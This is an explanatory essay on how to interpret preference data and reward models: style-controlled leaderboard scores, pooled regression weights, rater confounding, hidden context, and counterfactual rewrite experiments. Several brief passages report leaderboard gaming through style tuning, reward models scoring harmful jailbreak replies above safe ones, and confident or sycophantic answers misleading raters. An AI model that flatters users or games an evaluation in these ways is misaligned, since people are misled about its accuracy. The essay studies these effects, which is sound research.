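The difference between two models' style-controlled scores predicts how often voters would choose one over the other if their answers matched on the measured style features. This prediction assumes that each style feature has the same effect for every model and at every level of that feature. Data from Compar:IA casts doubt on this assumption. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and 6% higher odds among longer ones. Arena's proportional measure of length accounts for some of this difference, but Arena still uses one length coefficient for all comparisons.

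The score doesn't estimate a model's "intrinsic ability", which Li and colleagues hoped it would come closer to measuring. It also doesn't predict how the model would do if its developer told it to write shorter answers, because the model would have to leave something out. When Dubois and colleagues asked the baseline model to be concise, its win rate fell by 8 points even after length control. Either the short answers had lost content or the adjustment was too small.

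Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, and people voted on the chatbots' answers in blind comparisons. The weakest chatbot's typical answer was 61 tokens long. After its agent received the votes and trained it further, its typical answer was 508 tokens long, and its style-controlled gap to NVIDIA's own chatbot shrank from 207 points to 35. Further training may have improved other things too, but a 61-token answer often leaves out something the user wanted, and adjusting the score for length doesn't supply what is missing.

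The best defence of style control is that it can weaken the incentive to tune models for style. Developers compete for places on leaderboards, and adding headings or enthusiasm is easier than making a model more accurate. One example is the experimental Llama 4 Maverick, which fell under sentiment control. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's operators as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A control can reduce the reward for such tuning even if its coefficients aren't the true effects of style, so a moderately biased control may be better than none for this purpose. Length control, similarly, made AlpacaEval less sensitive to a request for more detail.

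This defence doesn't make the adjusted ranking a ranking of quality. On Compar:IA, the change in a model's score after controlling for formatting correlated at −0.98 with how much the model formats. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this confirms the adjustment works as designed but can't show whether it removed a bias or a real advantage. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which seems right to me because the gap shows how much a model's place depends on the adjustment. To find out which ranking is closer to what voters value, researchers would have to vary the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

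For weights on discovered attributes, the analyst has to decide attribute by attribute whether to hold length constant. A regression that includes length and 32 features holds length constant for all of them. That suits bold text, which adds almost no words, but it understates the value of worked examples if raters like the fuller explanation that examples bring. The regression also holds the other features constant, and some of those may be mediators too. An analyst who wants the full value of worked examples needs a separate regression that controls for accuracy and other attributes that merely accompany the examples, but leaves out length and anything else that the examples change.

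## How does the mix of prompts and raters change the estimates?

A weight can mislead even if the analyst has measured every attribute perfectly. When a rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the prompt's topic and difficulty cancel out, but any effect the prompt has on how much the rater values an attribute remains.

The earlier example of conciseness from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shows how this works. They give each task its own best level:

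score = β · (conciseness − best level)², with β negative.

Subtracting the score of B from that of A gives

β · (c_A − c_B) · (c_A + c_B − 2 · best level),

where c is the conciseness of each response. The weight on the difference in conciseness is therefore β · (c_A + c_B − 2 · best level). Suppose conciseness runs from 0 to 10, the best level is 8 for a summary and 3 for a story, and β is −0.1. If A is at 6 and B at 5, the weight is +0.5 for a summary and −0.5 for a story. It can also change sign within a task, since two summaries at 10 and 9 give −0.3. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) goes further and assumes that every combination of a prompt and two responses has its own weights.

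### What a pooled weight averages

A regression with one weight per feature has to average over these differences. Suppose there are several types of prompt, and type t makes up a share p_t of the pairs. Let z be the difference in the attribute between A and B, with variance v_t on type t. The difference in score between A and B on that type is w_t · z plus influences unrelated to z.

The slope of a line fitted to all pairs together is the covariance of z with the score difference, divided by the variance of z. If z averages zero within each type, the covariance is the sum of p_t · v_t · w_t over the types and the variance is the sum of p_t · v_t. So

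pooled weight = Σ (p_t · v_t · w_t) / Σ (p_t · v_t).

Each type's weight depends on how common it is and how much the attribute varies within it. Randomizing the order of the two responses in each preference pair guarantees the zero-mean condition.

Take hedging, which means qualifying an answer instead of committing to it. Suppose it is worth −1 on factual questions and +1 on contested ones, and that the two types are equally common. Each response either hedges or doesn't, so with random order the variance of z is simply the share of pairs in which exactly one response hedges. Say this happens in 90% of the factual pairs, because the dataset compares a cautious model with a confident one, but in only 10% of the contested pairs, because there both models nearly always hedge. Then

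pooled weight = (0.5 × 0.9 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = −0.8.

The simple average of −1 and +1 is 0, but the right weight for a service that handles only contested questions is +1. A weight of −0.8 would lead its developer to discourage hedging. On contested questions, that weight predicts that the hedged answer wins 31% of the time, but it actually wins 73%.

Logistic regression on the raters' choices gives nearly the same result. When only one response hedges, raters choose the hedged answer in 27% of factual pairs, 73% of contested pairs and 32% of pairs overall. The overall rate corresponds to a weight of −0.78.

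Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't change the weight, but changing the prompts changes it a lot. Even if raters' preferences stay the same, the pooled weight is 0 when there are nine contested questions for every factual one. It is also 0 when the two types stay equally common but the developer generates new answers to the contested questions so that exactly one answer hedges in 90% of those pairs.

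Statisticians have long known this result from studies of treatments. Hazlett and Shinkre (2024), in *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"*, trace the best-known version to a 1998 paper by Angrist. If a share d of a group gets a treatment, a regression counts the group in proportion to its size times d(1 − d), so among groups of equal size, those with half the people treated count most. *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects* (2026) gives the formula for regressors of any kind and notes that no group counts negatively. The pooled weight therefore can't fall outside the range of the separate ones.

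That guarantee covers one feature of interest. With several features, differences in one feature's value across prompts can distort another's weight, which Hazlett and Shinkre refer to as "contamination". Suppose hedging is again worth −1 on factual questions and +1 on contested ones, but now varies equally on both, and nobody cares about length. On factual questions, the hedged answer tends to be shorter ("I'm not sure"), with a correlation of −0.6 between hedging and length. On contested questions, it tends to be longer because it presents both sides, and the correlation is +0.6. Longer answers then do better on both types of question. Across the whole dataset, hedging and length are uncorrelated, so a regression that includes both gives hedging a weight of 0 and length a weight of 0.6. The analyst would conclude that raters like length and don't care about hedging, even though both attributes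 are measured perfectly.

### Separate weights for separate types of prompt

Hazlett and Shinkre argue that this is a specification problem, because the regression assumes one effect where there are several. They propose fitting a separate regression for each type of prompt, or adding terms that multiply each feature by the type, and then averaging the results over whatever mix of prompts is of interest. In the hedging example, this recovers the weights −1 and +1. For a service whose questions are 70% factual, the average would be −0.4, though the developer would do better to apply each type's own weight.

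The separate estimates are less precise because each uses fewer pairs. Of the 10,000 pairs in the example, 4,500 show how raters judge hedging on factual questions and only 500 show how they judge it on contested ones. The standard errors are about 0.03 for factual questions and 0.10 for contested ones, so the estimate for contested questions would still be clearly positive. With only 1,000 pairs in total, its standard error would be about 0.32.

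Knowing which types to separate is harder, and a test of predictive accuracy may not help much. In the hedging example, separate weights reverse the recommendation for half of all prompts but raise the AUC only from 0.64 to 0.67. Movva and colleagues found that adding interactions between prompt and response to their embeddings raised the average AUC only from 0.717 to 0.726. Prompts could still matter, because a reversal that affects one feature among thirty could easily go unnoticed in an average gain of 0.01.

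The feature also has to be measured equally well on each type. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows how unequal measurement can distort an estimate, using 35,618 job postings that a language model had labelled as remote or not. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more based on these labels, but about 15% more after correction. The model was nearly always right when it labelled a job as remote, so checking a sample of the jobs labelled remote would have revealed no problem. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and these paid better than the ones it caught. It tended to miss remote jobs with long descriptions, which are usually for better-paid positions. Labelling more postings the same way would have made the estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

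A hedging detector could fail in the same way. Suppose it never flags an unhedged answer and catches all the hedging on factual questions ("I'm not sure") but only half on contested questions ("many people would disagree"). Suppose also that both answers hedge in 90% of contested pairs and only one hedges in the rest. The detector flags just one answer in half of the pairs where both hedge, so false differences make up 45% of contested pairs, while the real differences it detects make up only 5%. Even an analyst who separates the two types of question would then estimate the weight on contested questions as +0.1 instead of +1. Finding this error requires reading unflagged answers for each type of prompt.

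### Weights that change sign between datasets

Real preference datasets differ in their prompts, and some features have positive weights in one dataset and negative weights in another. To compare the datasets, Movva and colleagues chose features general enough to occur in several of them and had a language model judge which response showed more of each feature, for 10,000 pairs per dataset. Using one judge at least kept each feature's definition the same across datasets. As before, they controlled for length.

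Flippant jokes raise a response's win rate on Reddit and in Arena but lower it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly prefer an informal tone, but the largest effect in PRISM is an aversion to it. A critical stance that emphasises harms helps on Reddit and hurts in Community Alignment. Direct answers with specific details do well across datasets.

The weights don't carry over between datasets, but the prompts, the responses and the raters all change, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three is responsible. Humour's higher weight in Arena than in PRISM, for example, doesn't establish that Arena's voters like jokes more. PRISM's annotators were encouraged to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, where many people who enjoy jokes would find one out of place. The jokes also differ in origin, since people wrote those on Reddit and language models wrote those in HH-RLHF.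 And because only length is held constant, a joke may replace the answer in one dataset and accompany it in another.

A pooled weight can also come mostly from prompts where the attribute is out of place. This may explain the 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment, which Movva and colleagues trace to responses that raised the subject when it was irrelevant. Because the dataset's developers asked for answers with diverse values, one of the four answers to almost any prompt could express concern for the environment. Most answers to a question about insulating a house would mention energy use, so the feature would vary little there. If so, the formula gives most of the weight to prompts unrelated to the environment and very little to questions about insulation. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model could also penalize sustainability on prompts where it is relevant.

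The same formula applies when developers combine datasets, with datasets in place of prompt types. Each dataset's influence depends on the number of pairs in which the attribute differs, not on its size. Suppose jokes have a weight of −0.5 in a dataset of 100,000 pairs and +0.5 in a dataset of 20,000 pairs. If only one response contains a joke in 2% of the first dataset's pairs and 20% of the second's, the datasets contribute 2,000 and 4,000 informative pairs. The pooled weight is then about +0.17, which has the same sign as the weight in the smaller dataset.

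Unlike this regression, a reward model reads the prompt, so it can learn to reward jokes on one dataset's prompts and penalise them on the other's, provided the prompts look different. If they look alike and the labels conflict, the reward model also learns some average. HH-RLHF and Arena have an important conflict over refusals. In HH-RLHF, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points, while Arena's voters penalise refusals. Before mixing datasets, a developer should compare their weights feature by feature and decide which to follow where they disagree, because otherwise the result will depend on how many informative pairs each dataset contains.

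### Raters who write their own prompts

Fitting separate weights for each type of prompt works if the same kinds of people judge every type. When people judge answers to their own questions, as on Chatbot Arena, the weights may differ between prompt types because the raters differ.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar list the assumptions that would let an analyst read observed choices as effects of the texts. *Consistency* means that the recorded label is the choice the rater would make whenever they saw that pair. *Unconfoundedness* means that the prompts and responses a rater sees are unrelated to the choices they would make. *Positivity* means that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of occurring. No dataset can satisfy positivity, because nobody will ever write most possible texts, so they replace it with *latent positivity*, the weaker condition on attributes described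 earlier. They also add *latent sufficiency*, which means that a limited set of attributes determines how raters score a response. If these assumptions hold, the share of raters who chose A in the data equals the share who would choose A if raters were assigned to the pair at random.

Unconfoundedness depends on who judges the texts, so it can fail even if the analyst has measured every attribute. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon and like them. Suppose only experts ask niche questions, and they value jargon at +1 while everyone else values it at −1. An analyst who fits a separate weight for each type of question finds +1 on niche questions and −1 on ordinary ones. The data would look the same if everyone liked jargon on niche questions and disliked it elsewhere. The two explanations imply opposite predictions about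 whether a patient newly diagnosed with a rare disease would like jargon in an answer about it, and more votes from the same source can't show which is right.

The dataset's builders can separate the effects of prompts and raters in two ways. They can assign prompts to raters at random, although raters then have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Or they can record which raters are experts and compare choices within each group. The second method requires overlap, meaning that people in each group sometimes judge every kind of prompt, so it doesn't work if laypeople never ask niche questions.

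Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much overlap matters using HH-RLHF. Raters judged half of this dataset by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness, and the prompts in the two halves are very different. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had added artificial labels so that every pair has a label for both objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could therefore vary how often the prompt type matched the rater's objective, from 100%, as in the original data, to 50%, where the two are unrelated.

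They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 pairs at each setting. All three used the rater's objective, which a developer often wouldn't know. The base model takes the objective as an additional input. The two-headed model computes a single representation of the text and passes it to a separate scoring layer for each objective. The adversarial model adds a network trained to predict the objective from that representation, and the representation is trained to make this prediction difficult. This is meant to remove information about the type of prompt while keeping whatever affects the rater's choice.

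The table gives their accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a harmlessness verdict on an ordinary request for help. Guessing would give 50%.

| Training pairs in which prompt type and objective match | Base | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With no mismatched pairs in training, all three models stay below 55%, and the more elaborate designs do slightly worse than the base model. The same models reach 64 to 68% on matched cases, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would not have noticed the problem. When 10% of the training pairs are mismatched, the adversarial model gains more than five points and the base model gains one. The better designs make good use of overlap, but they still need some in the training data.

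Confounding does not explain all of the gap between matched and mismatched cases. Even when prompt type and objective are unrelated, the adversarial model is right on 66.3% of matched cases and 63.7% of mismatched ones, perhaps because the artificial labels are harder to predict. This difference accounts for 2.6 points of the 15-point gap in the original data.

### Raters with different tastes

Random assignment of prompts removes the confounding, but a pooled weight still averages over raters who differ. The formula for prompt types applies here too, so each rater counts in proportion to how many pairs they judged and how much the attribute varied in those pairs. A few highly active raters can therefore determine a weight.

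If a dataset records who judged each pair, the analyst can estimate how much raters differ. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment with a random-slopes model, which gives each annotator a weight of their own, drawn from a bell curve:

weight of annotator a ~ Normal(β, τ²).

β is the average weight across annotators, and τ is how much that weight varies between them. Both come from fitting a regression for each annotator and then combining the results, which separates real differences between annotators from the noise in each person's estimate.

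Annotators disagreed most about paragraphs versus bulleted lists. Writing in paragraphs has the most negative effect of any feature in the dataset, lowering the win rate by 48 points. Its average weight in the random-slopes model is −0.37, but the spread is 0.42, about twice that of any other feature. By the model's estimate, 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. This figure is roughly the share of a bell curve that lies above zero, so it depends on annotators' weights following that shape. Some of the spread may also come from what annotators asked about, since they started their own conversations and lists are more useful for planning a trip than for discussing beliefs. The ranking of features by disagreement seems stable, with a correlation of 0.77 between two halves of the annotators.

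The weight on sustainability also varies, with an average of −0.28 and a spread of 0.22, which would put about 10% of annotators above zero. It differs significantly by annotators' politics and country. Irrelevance may explain why the average is so negative, but annotators' attitudes, or the different questions they ask, also seem to matter.

It is much easier to know that raters differ than to know what a particular rater wants. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found stable differences in how much PRISM participants weight length, but could estimate individual weights only poorly from about six conversations each. Movva and colleagues fit personal weights for the paragraph feature in Community Alignment, using up to 16 conversations per annotator, which improved the AUC of their predictions by about one point.

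### Averaging over hidden context

Most preference datasets are used without any record of who the rater was or what they were trying to judge. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood.

In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on university admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 point of value when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 points. The average user gains 3.2 points, but the answer that mentions the grant wins 20% of comparisons. A regression gives mentioning the grant a weight of −1.4, and training on the data makes the chatbot mention it less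 often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model free to give each response any score, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of responses. Ranking by Borda count amounts to converting each person's valuation of a response into its rank among all responses and averaging the ranks. A low-income student's 20 points therefore affect this answer's score only through the number of other answers they raise it above.

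The result also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose 60% of raters rank lists first, short prose second and long prose last, and the other 40% rank short prose first, long prose second and lists last.

- Lists beat each kind of prose 60% of the time, so their average is 60%.
- Short prose beats lists 40% of the time and long prose always, for an average of 70%.
- Long prose beats lists 40% of the time and short prose never, for an average of 20%.

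Short prose scores highest, although most raters prefer lists to short prose. If the developer removes long prose, which is nobody's first choice, lists score highest. Raters who like lists could get the same result by pretending to prefer long prose to short prose. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives people this kind of incentive to misreport.

When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, as careless mistakes might, a ranking learned by averaging over it still matches the ranking by average value. An attribute that divides raters violates this condition because people disagree more about responses that have it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. Whitfill and Slocum reach a similar conclusion about developers who care more about some prompts than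 others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, can at least detect hidden context. It trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. If raters disagree for reasons the text doesn't reveal, the range is wide. From these ranges they compute r², the share of the variation in scores that the text accounts for. In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method detected the conflict between objectives without being given any information about it.

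The conflict also affected which responses ordinary reward models scored higher. The researchers tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful content. A model trained on the helpfulness half scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for a model trained on both. Scoring each response by the bottom end of its predicted range, which penalises responses that people disagree about, lowered the rate to 13% in the best version. That version was 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on both halves.

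A low r² doesn't identify the missing variable. Raters may have had different tastes, followed different instructions, or been careless. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend reading the responses with the widest ranges to find out which. If the dataset includes rater identities, an analyst can also check whether the same people keep choosing the same side.

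## What do experiments that change one attribute at a time show?

Experimenters can keep attributes from varying together by creating counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ in only one attribute. If raters see the same answer about Spain's football titles with and without bullet points, accuracy can't explain their choice, because both versions list the same titles. The share who choose the bulleted version measures how much raters value bullet points, without a regression.

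Writing thousands of such pairs by hand is expensive, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite existing responses. They tell it to change one attribute and leave the rest alone, but it also corrects typos, smooths the tone and alters the length. Anyone who prefers the rewrite may be reacting to these other changes.

### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel much of this tidying. Their method measures how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute. The quantity they want is an average treatment effect:

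effect = average of [R(x, y with the attribute) − R(x, y without it)],

where R is the reward model's score and the two versions of the response y to prompt x are otherwise identical. The average can cover all responses in a dataset, only those that had the attribute to begin with, or only those that lacked it. The results can differ, since making a good answer unhelpful may change its score more than making a poor answer helpful.

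The procedure has three steps:

1. A language model (GPT-4o in their experiments) rewrites the response to reverse the attribute, for example from long to short.
2. It rewrites the result to restore the attribute, from short back to long.
3. The researchers set the original aside and compare the scores of the two rewrites.

One example tests whether starting a film review with a vowel changes its score from a reward model, which it shouldn't. The original review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o rewrites it to start with "Great" but also fixes the spelling, and the score rises to −5.6. Comparing these two texts suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite starts with "It" again, keeps the correct spelling and also scores −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero.

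The algebra is short. Suppose the score is the sum of two parts:

R = a(attribute, fixed features) + b(incidental features).

Rewriting a response preserves fixed features, such as its topic, but may change incidental ones, such as spelling. Suppose a response's score is the sum of a, the contribution of the attribute being studied, and b, the contribution of incidental features. If the original has the attribute, it scores a(with) + b(untidy). A first rewrite that removes the attribute scores a(without) + b(tidy), and a second that restores it scores a(with) + b(tidy). Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives the attribute's effect, a(with) − a(without), plus an error of b(untidy) − b(tidy). Subtracting it from the second rewrite's score gives the attribute's effect without that error. The tidying needn't be identical each time, as long as it has the same effect on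 average.

RATE relies on two assumptions. The first is that the incidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o adds headings when it lengthens a text and removes them when it shortens one, the estimated effect of length includes the effect of headings. The second is that the incidental features add to the score without interacting with the attribute. Suppose a reward model gives a longer text 0.1 extra points if it is untidy and 0.4 if it is tidy. Because RATE compares tidy texts, its estimate would be 0.4 even for a dataset of untidy ones. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the estimate is correct on average and becomes more precise as the dataset grows. They do not claim that the assumptions always hold.

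*RewardExplainer* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the assumption about direction. An AI judge scored ordinary rewrites at 9.38 out of 10 when they added an attribute but only 7.97 when they removed one. A second judge gave 9.44 and 8.43. If a rewriter leaves traces of an attribute it should have removed, the two versions differ too little and the estimated effect is too small. A more elaborate rewriting procedure narrowed the gap, raising the first judge's scores to 9.60 and 9.32.

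### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested the method in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added typos to film reviews that start with a vowel and left the other reviews alone. The more typos they added, the more a starting vowel appeared to lower the score, both when they compared average scores and when they compared originals with single rewrites. The double-rewrite estimate of the effect stayed near zero.

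In another test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that predicts whether a review is positive. Length should hardly affect its output. They selected about 9,000 reviews so that length and positive sentiment were unrelated, then strengthened the relationship in steps until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The effect of length estimated by the plain comparison grew with each step. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed close to zero, although the one from the single rewrite drifted downwards.

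These tests support the method for attributes that a rewriter can easily switch on and off. Typos are an especially favourable case because GPT-4o almost always fixes them, whatever else it has to change.

### How much reward models respond to length

RATE found much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness in three public reward models than a plain comparison of average scores did, but larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of plain comparisons.

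The printed examples show how this happens. One answer about first-person shooter games has no capital letters and scores 0.117. A longer rewrite, which also has proper capitals, scores 0.155. Shortening that rewrite lowers the score to 0.147, so length accounts for about 0.007 of the 0.038 gain. Averaged over the eight randomly chosen examples printed for length, the estimated effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two.

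RATE measures reward models, not people, because it involves no human raters. Even if length has only a small estimated effect on reward, training can still make answers longer. By the covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues, this happens if the starting model's longer answers tend to score higher for other reasons. Reber and colleagues also say it is unclear how their estimates translate into a trained model's behaviour.

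### Putting the pairs before people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE's double rewrite to make pairs for both human raters and reward models. They studied five attributes: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each attribute, they made 100 pairs in which one version had more of it, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

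The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research and judged the pairs themselves, because the subject requires expertise. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for the other four attributes.

| Attribute increased | How often people chose the version with more of it | How often four reward models did, on average |
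|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly less than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | far less than the reward models | about 61% |

People clearly liked structure and disliked jargon and extra length. The reward models also favoured structure, but they failed to penalise jargon or extra length. Their 47.5% for jargon is close to no preference either way. Across all five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

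Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the difference in each attribute between two responses with which one was chosen. On the altered pairs, the average correlation over the five attributes is −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. They say the attributes are nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, but this overlooks the opposite signs. The human average also obscures people's strong liking for structure and strong dislike of jargon, because it combines the two.

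The percentages count majority votes, which makes preferences look stronger than they are among individual raters. If three raters each choose the longer response 39% of the time, independently and without ties, the majority chooses it about 34% of the time. By the same calculation, the results for jargon and structure correspond to individual rates of about 30% and 80%. These individual rates are the ones comparable to win rates from ordinary preference data.

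### Do weights from ordinary data predict these reactions?

The same researchers examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the preference data used to train the four reward models. Length, vagueness and sycophancy had about the same correlation with the Skywork labels as with people's choices on the altered pairs. The correlation for structure was much weaker in Skywork. When only one response had a list, that response was chosen in 65.5% of the Skywork pairs, while an individual rater in the experiment chose it roughly 80% of the time. When only one response had jargon, that response was chosen in 54.4% of the Skywork pairs, but people mostly rejected jargon when it was added to an answer.

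An analyst who took the Skywork association as evidence of what people value would therefore have been wrong about whether they like jargon. Confounding is a natural explanation, since experts' answers probably contain both more jargon and better information. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, that raters notice an attribute more when it is the main difference between two texts.

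But the two sets of pairs also differ in their prompts, their raters and how much jargon they contain. The jargon rewrites were meant for a "technically proficient audience", while the questions came from ordinary Arena users. In the paper's illustration, "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" becomes a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Few natural responses contain jargon that heavy. A reader could dislike such a rewrite and still appreciate the correct technical term in an answer about tax law. The experiment shows that the weight from ordinary data doesn't predict reactions to heavy, unnecessary jargon, but it doesn't show how much of the gap is omitted-attribute bias.

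Five attributes are also too few to estimate how often regression weights from ordinary data are misleading. A better test would use the same prompts and raters, change each attribute by an amount that occurs naturally, and compare its regression weight with its experimental effect.

### Readers infer one attribute from another

Even a perfect counterfactual pair doesn't show why a rater prefers one version. A more confident answer can seem more accurate even when both answers contain the same facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found this problem before methods like RATE existed. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, they instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves.

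| Instruction on tone | Answers in which crowdworkers found factual errors | Answers in which the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers contained the most errors, but crowdworkers found the fewest in them, even though the instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. A feature built from their verdicts would therefore measure tone as well as accuracy.

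The instruction changed the whole answer, so these weren't counterfactual pairs. Refusals rose from 3.5% without an instruction to 24% with the cautious one, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the figures above, but the other differences make it hard to say how much people value confidence itself. These differences matter less for the finding that crowdworkers missed errors, because that finding comes from comparing their verdicts with the researchers' within each tone.

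Later experiments made smaller changes. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used a language model to add phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "undoubtedly" to a neutral answer, keeping the claims and level of detail the same. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment with confidence indicators, such as a label or percentage shown with the answer. People gave answers marked high-confidence an average accuracy rating of 3.77, compared with 3.62 for those marked low-confidence. The difference is small, but the indicator explained about as much of the variation in perceived accuracy as whether the answer was correct.

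Hedging can lower perceived accuracy too. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges to wrong messages reduced people's acceptance of them from 59% to 34% and their correctness ratings by 17 points out of 100. Those effects are desirable, but misplaced hedges also lowered the perceived correctness of messages that were right.

When the responses in a counterfactual pair differ only in how confident they sound, a rater's preference between them partly reflects how accurate the tone makes each one seem. The effect might be much smaller if raters had a reliable fact-checker. A developer could run the experiment with and without one to learn whether users enjoy confidence or are misled by it.

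### The size of the change matters

A single comparison also gives little information about an attribute that people like in moderation. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports an experiment with responses to personal and work conflicts, written at five levels from critical to hyper-sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence rose from critical to neutral or affirmative responses, then fell for the two most sycophantic levels. An experimenter who compared only critical and affirmative responses would conclude that people like validation, while one who compared only affirmative and hyper-sycophantic responses would conclude that they dislike it. A regression with one weight for sycophancy can't capture this rise and fall, because it fits the same effect to every step up in sycophancy.

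The roughly 50% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found is compatible with two other studies of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people gave an "objective" chatbot an average of 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one, but ratings of the ordinary version didn't differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues instructed their rewriter to agree with the user without going "over the top", and the alternative was an answer without flattery,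 not one that challenged the user.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, controlled how strongly a language model sought a relationship with the user without rewriting its responses. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to this behavior, and added or subtracted different amounts of it while the model wrote. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to four weeks of conversations with the model at one of five strengths.

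Over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions on average about 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. Moderate versions did best. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed. The engagement advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, so a preference pair, which records a first impression, would have overstated how much people liked the attribute after a month.

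Steering gives finer control than a rewriting instruction, but Kirk and colleagues still varied a bundle of attributes. Their relationship-seeking models joke more, simulate emotions, claim to have had experiences and disclose more about themselves. The trial can't show whether people would like the jokes without the simulated emotions. An experiment would have to vary several attributes at random to separate their effects.

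### Why the studies seem to disagree about length

In ordinary preference data, longer answers usually win. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that, controlling for judged accuracy, a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. It also estimates that only 9% of users prefer shorter responses. But in the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, most raters rejected the longer version.

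An experiment with lawyers seems to point the other way again. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better of two documents was nearly always longer. In a follow-up, 12 lawyers judged pairs they had seen before, but with the weaker document regenerated to be the longer one. For example, if the excellent version had 2,000 words and the original weaker one had 1,000, the regenerated one had about 3,000. The excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

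Yang and colleagues split the original advantage with a simple model. If quality contributes Q and length contributes L, and the follow-up only reverses the sign of L, then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437,

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About two thirds of the excellent version's advantage therefore goes with length. They caution that this isn't necessarily a bias, since a document with three times as many words may contain more useful analysis.

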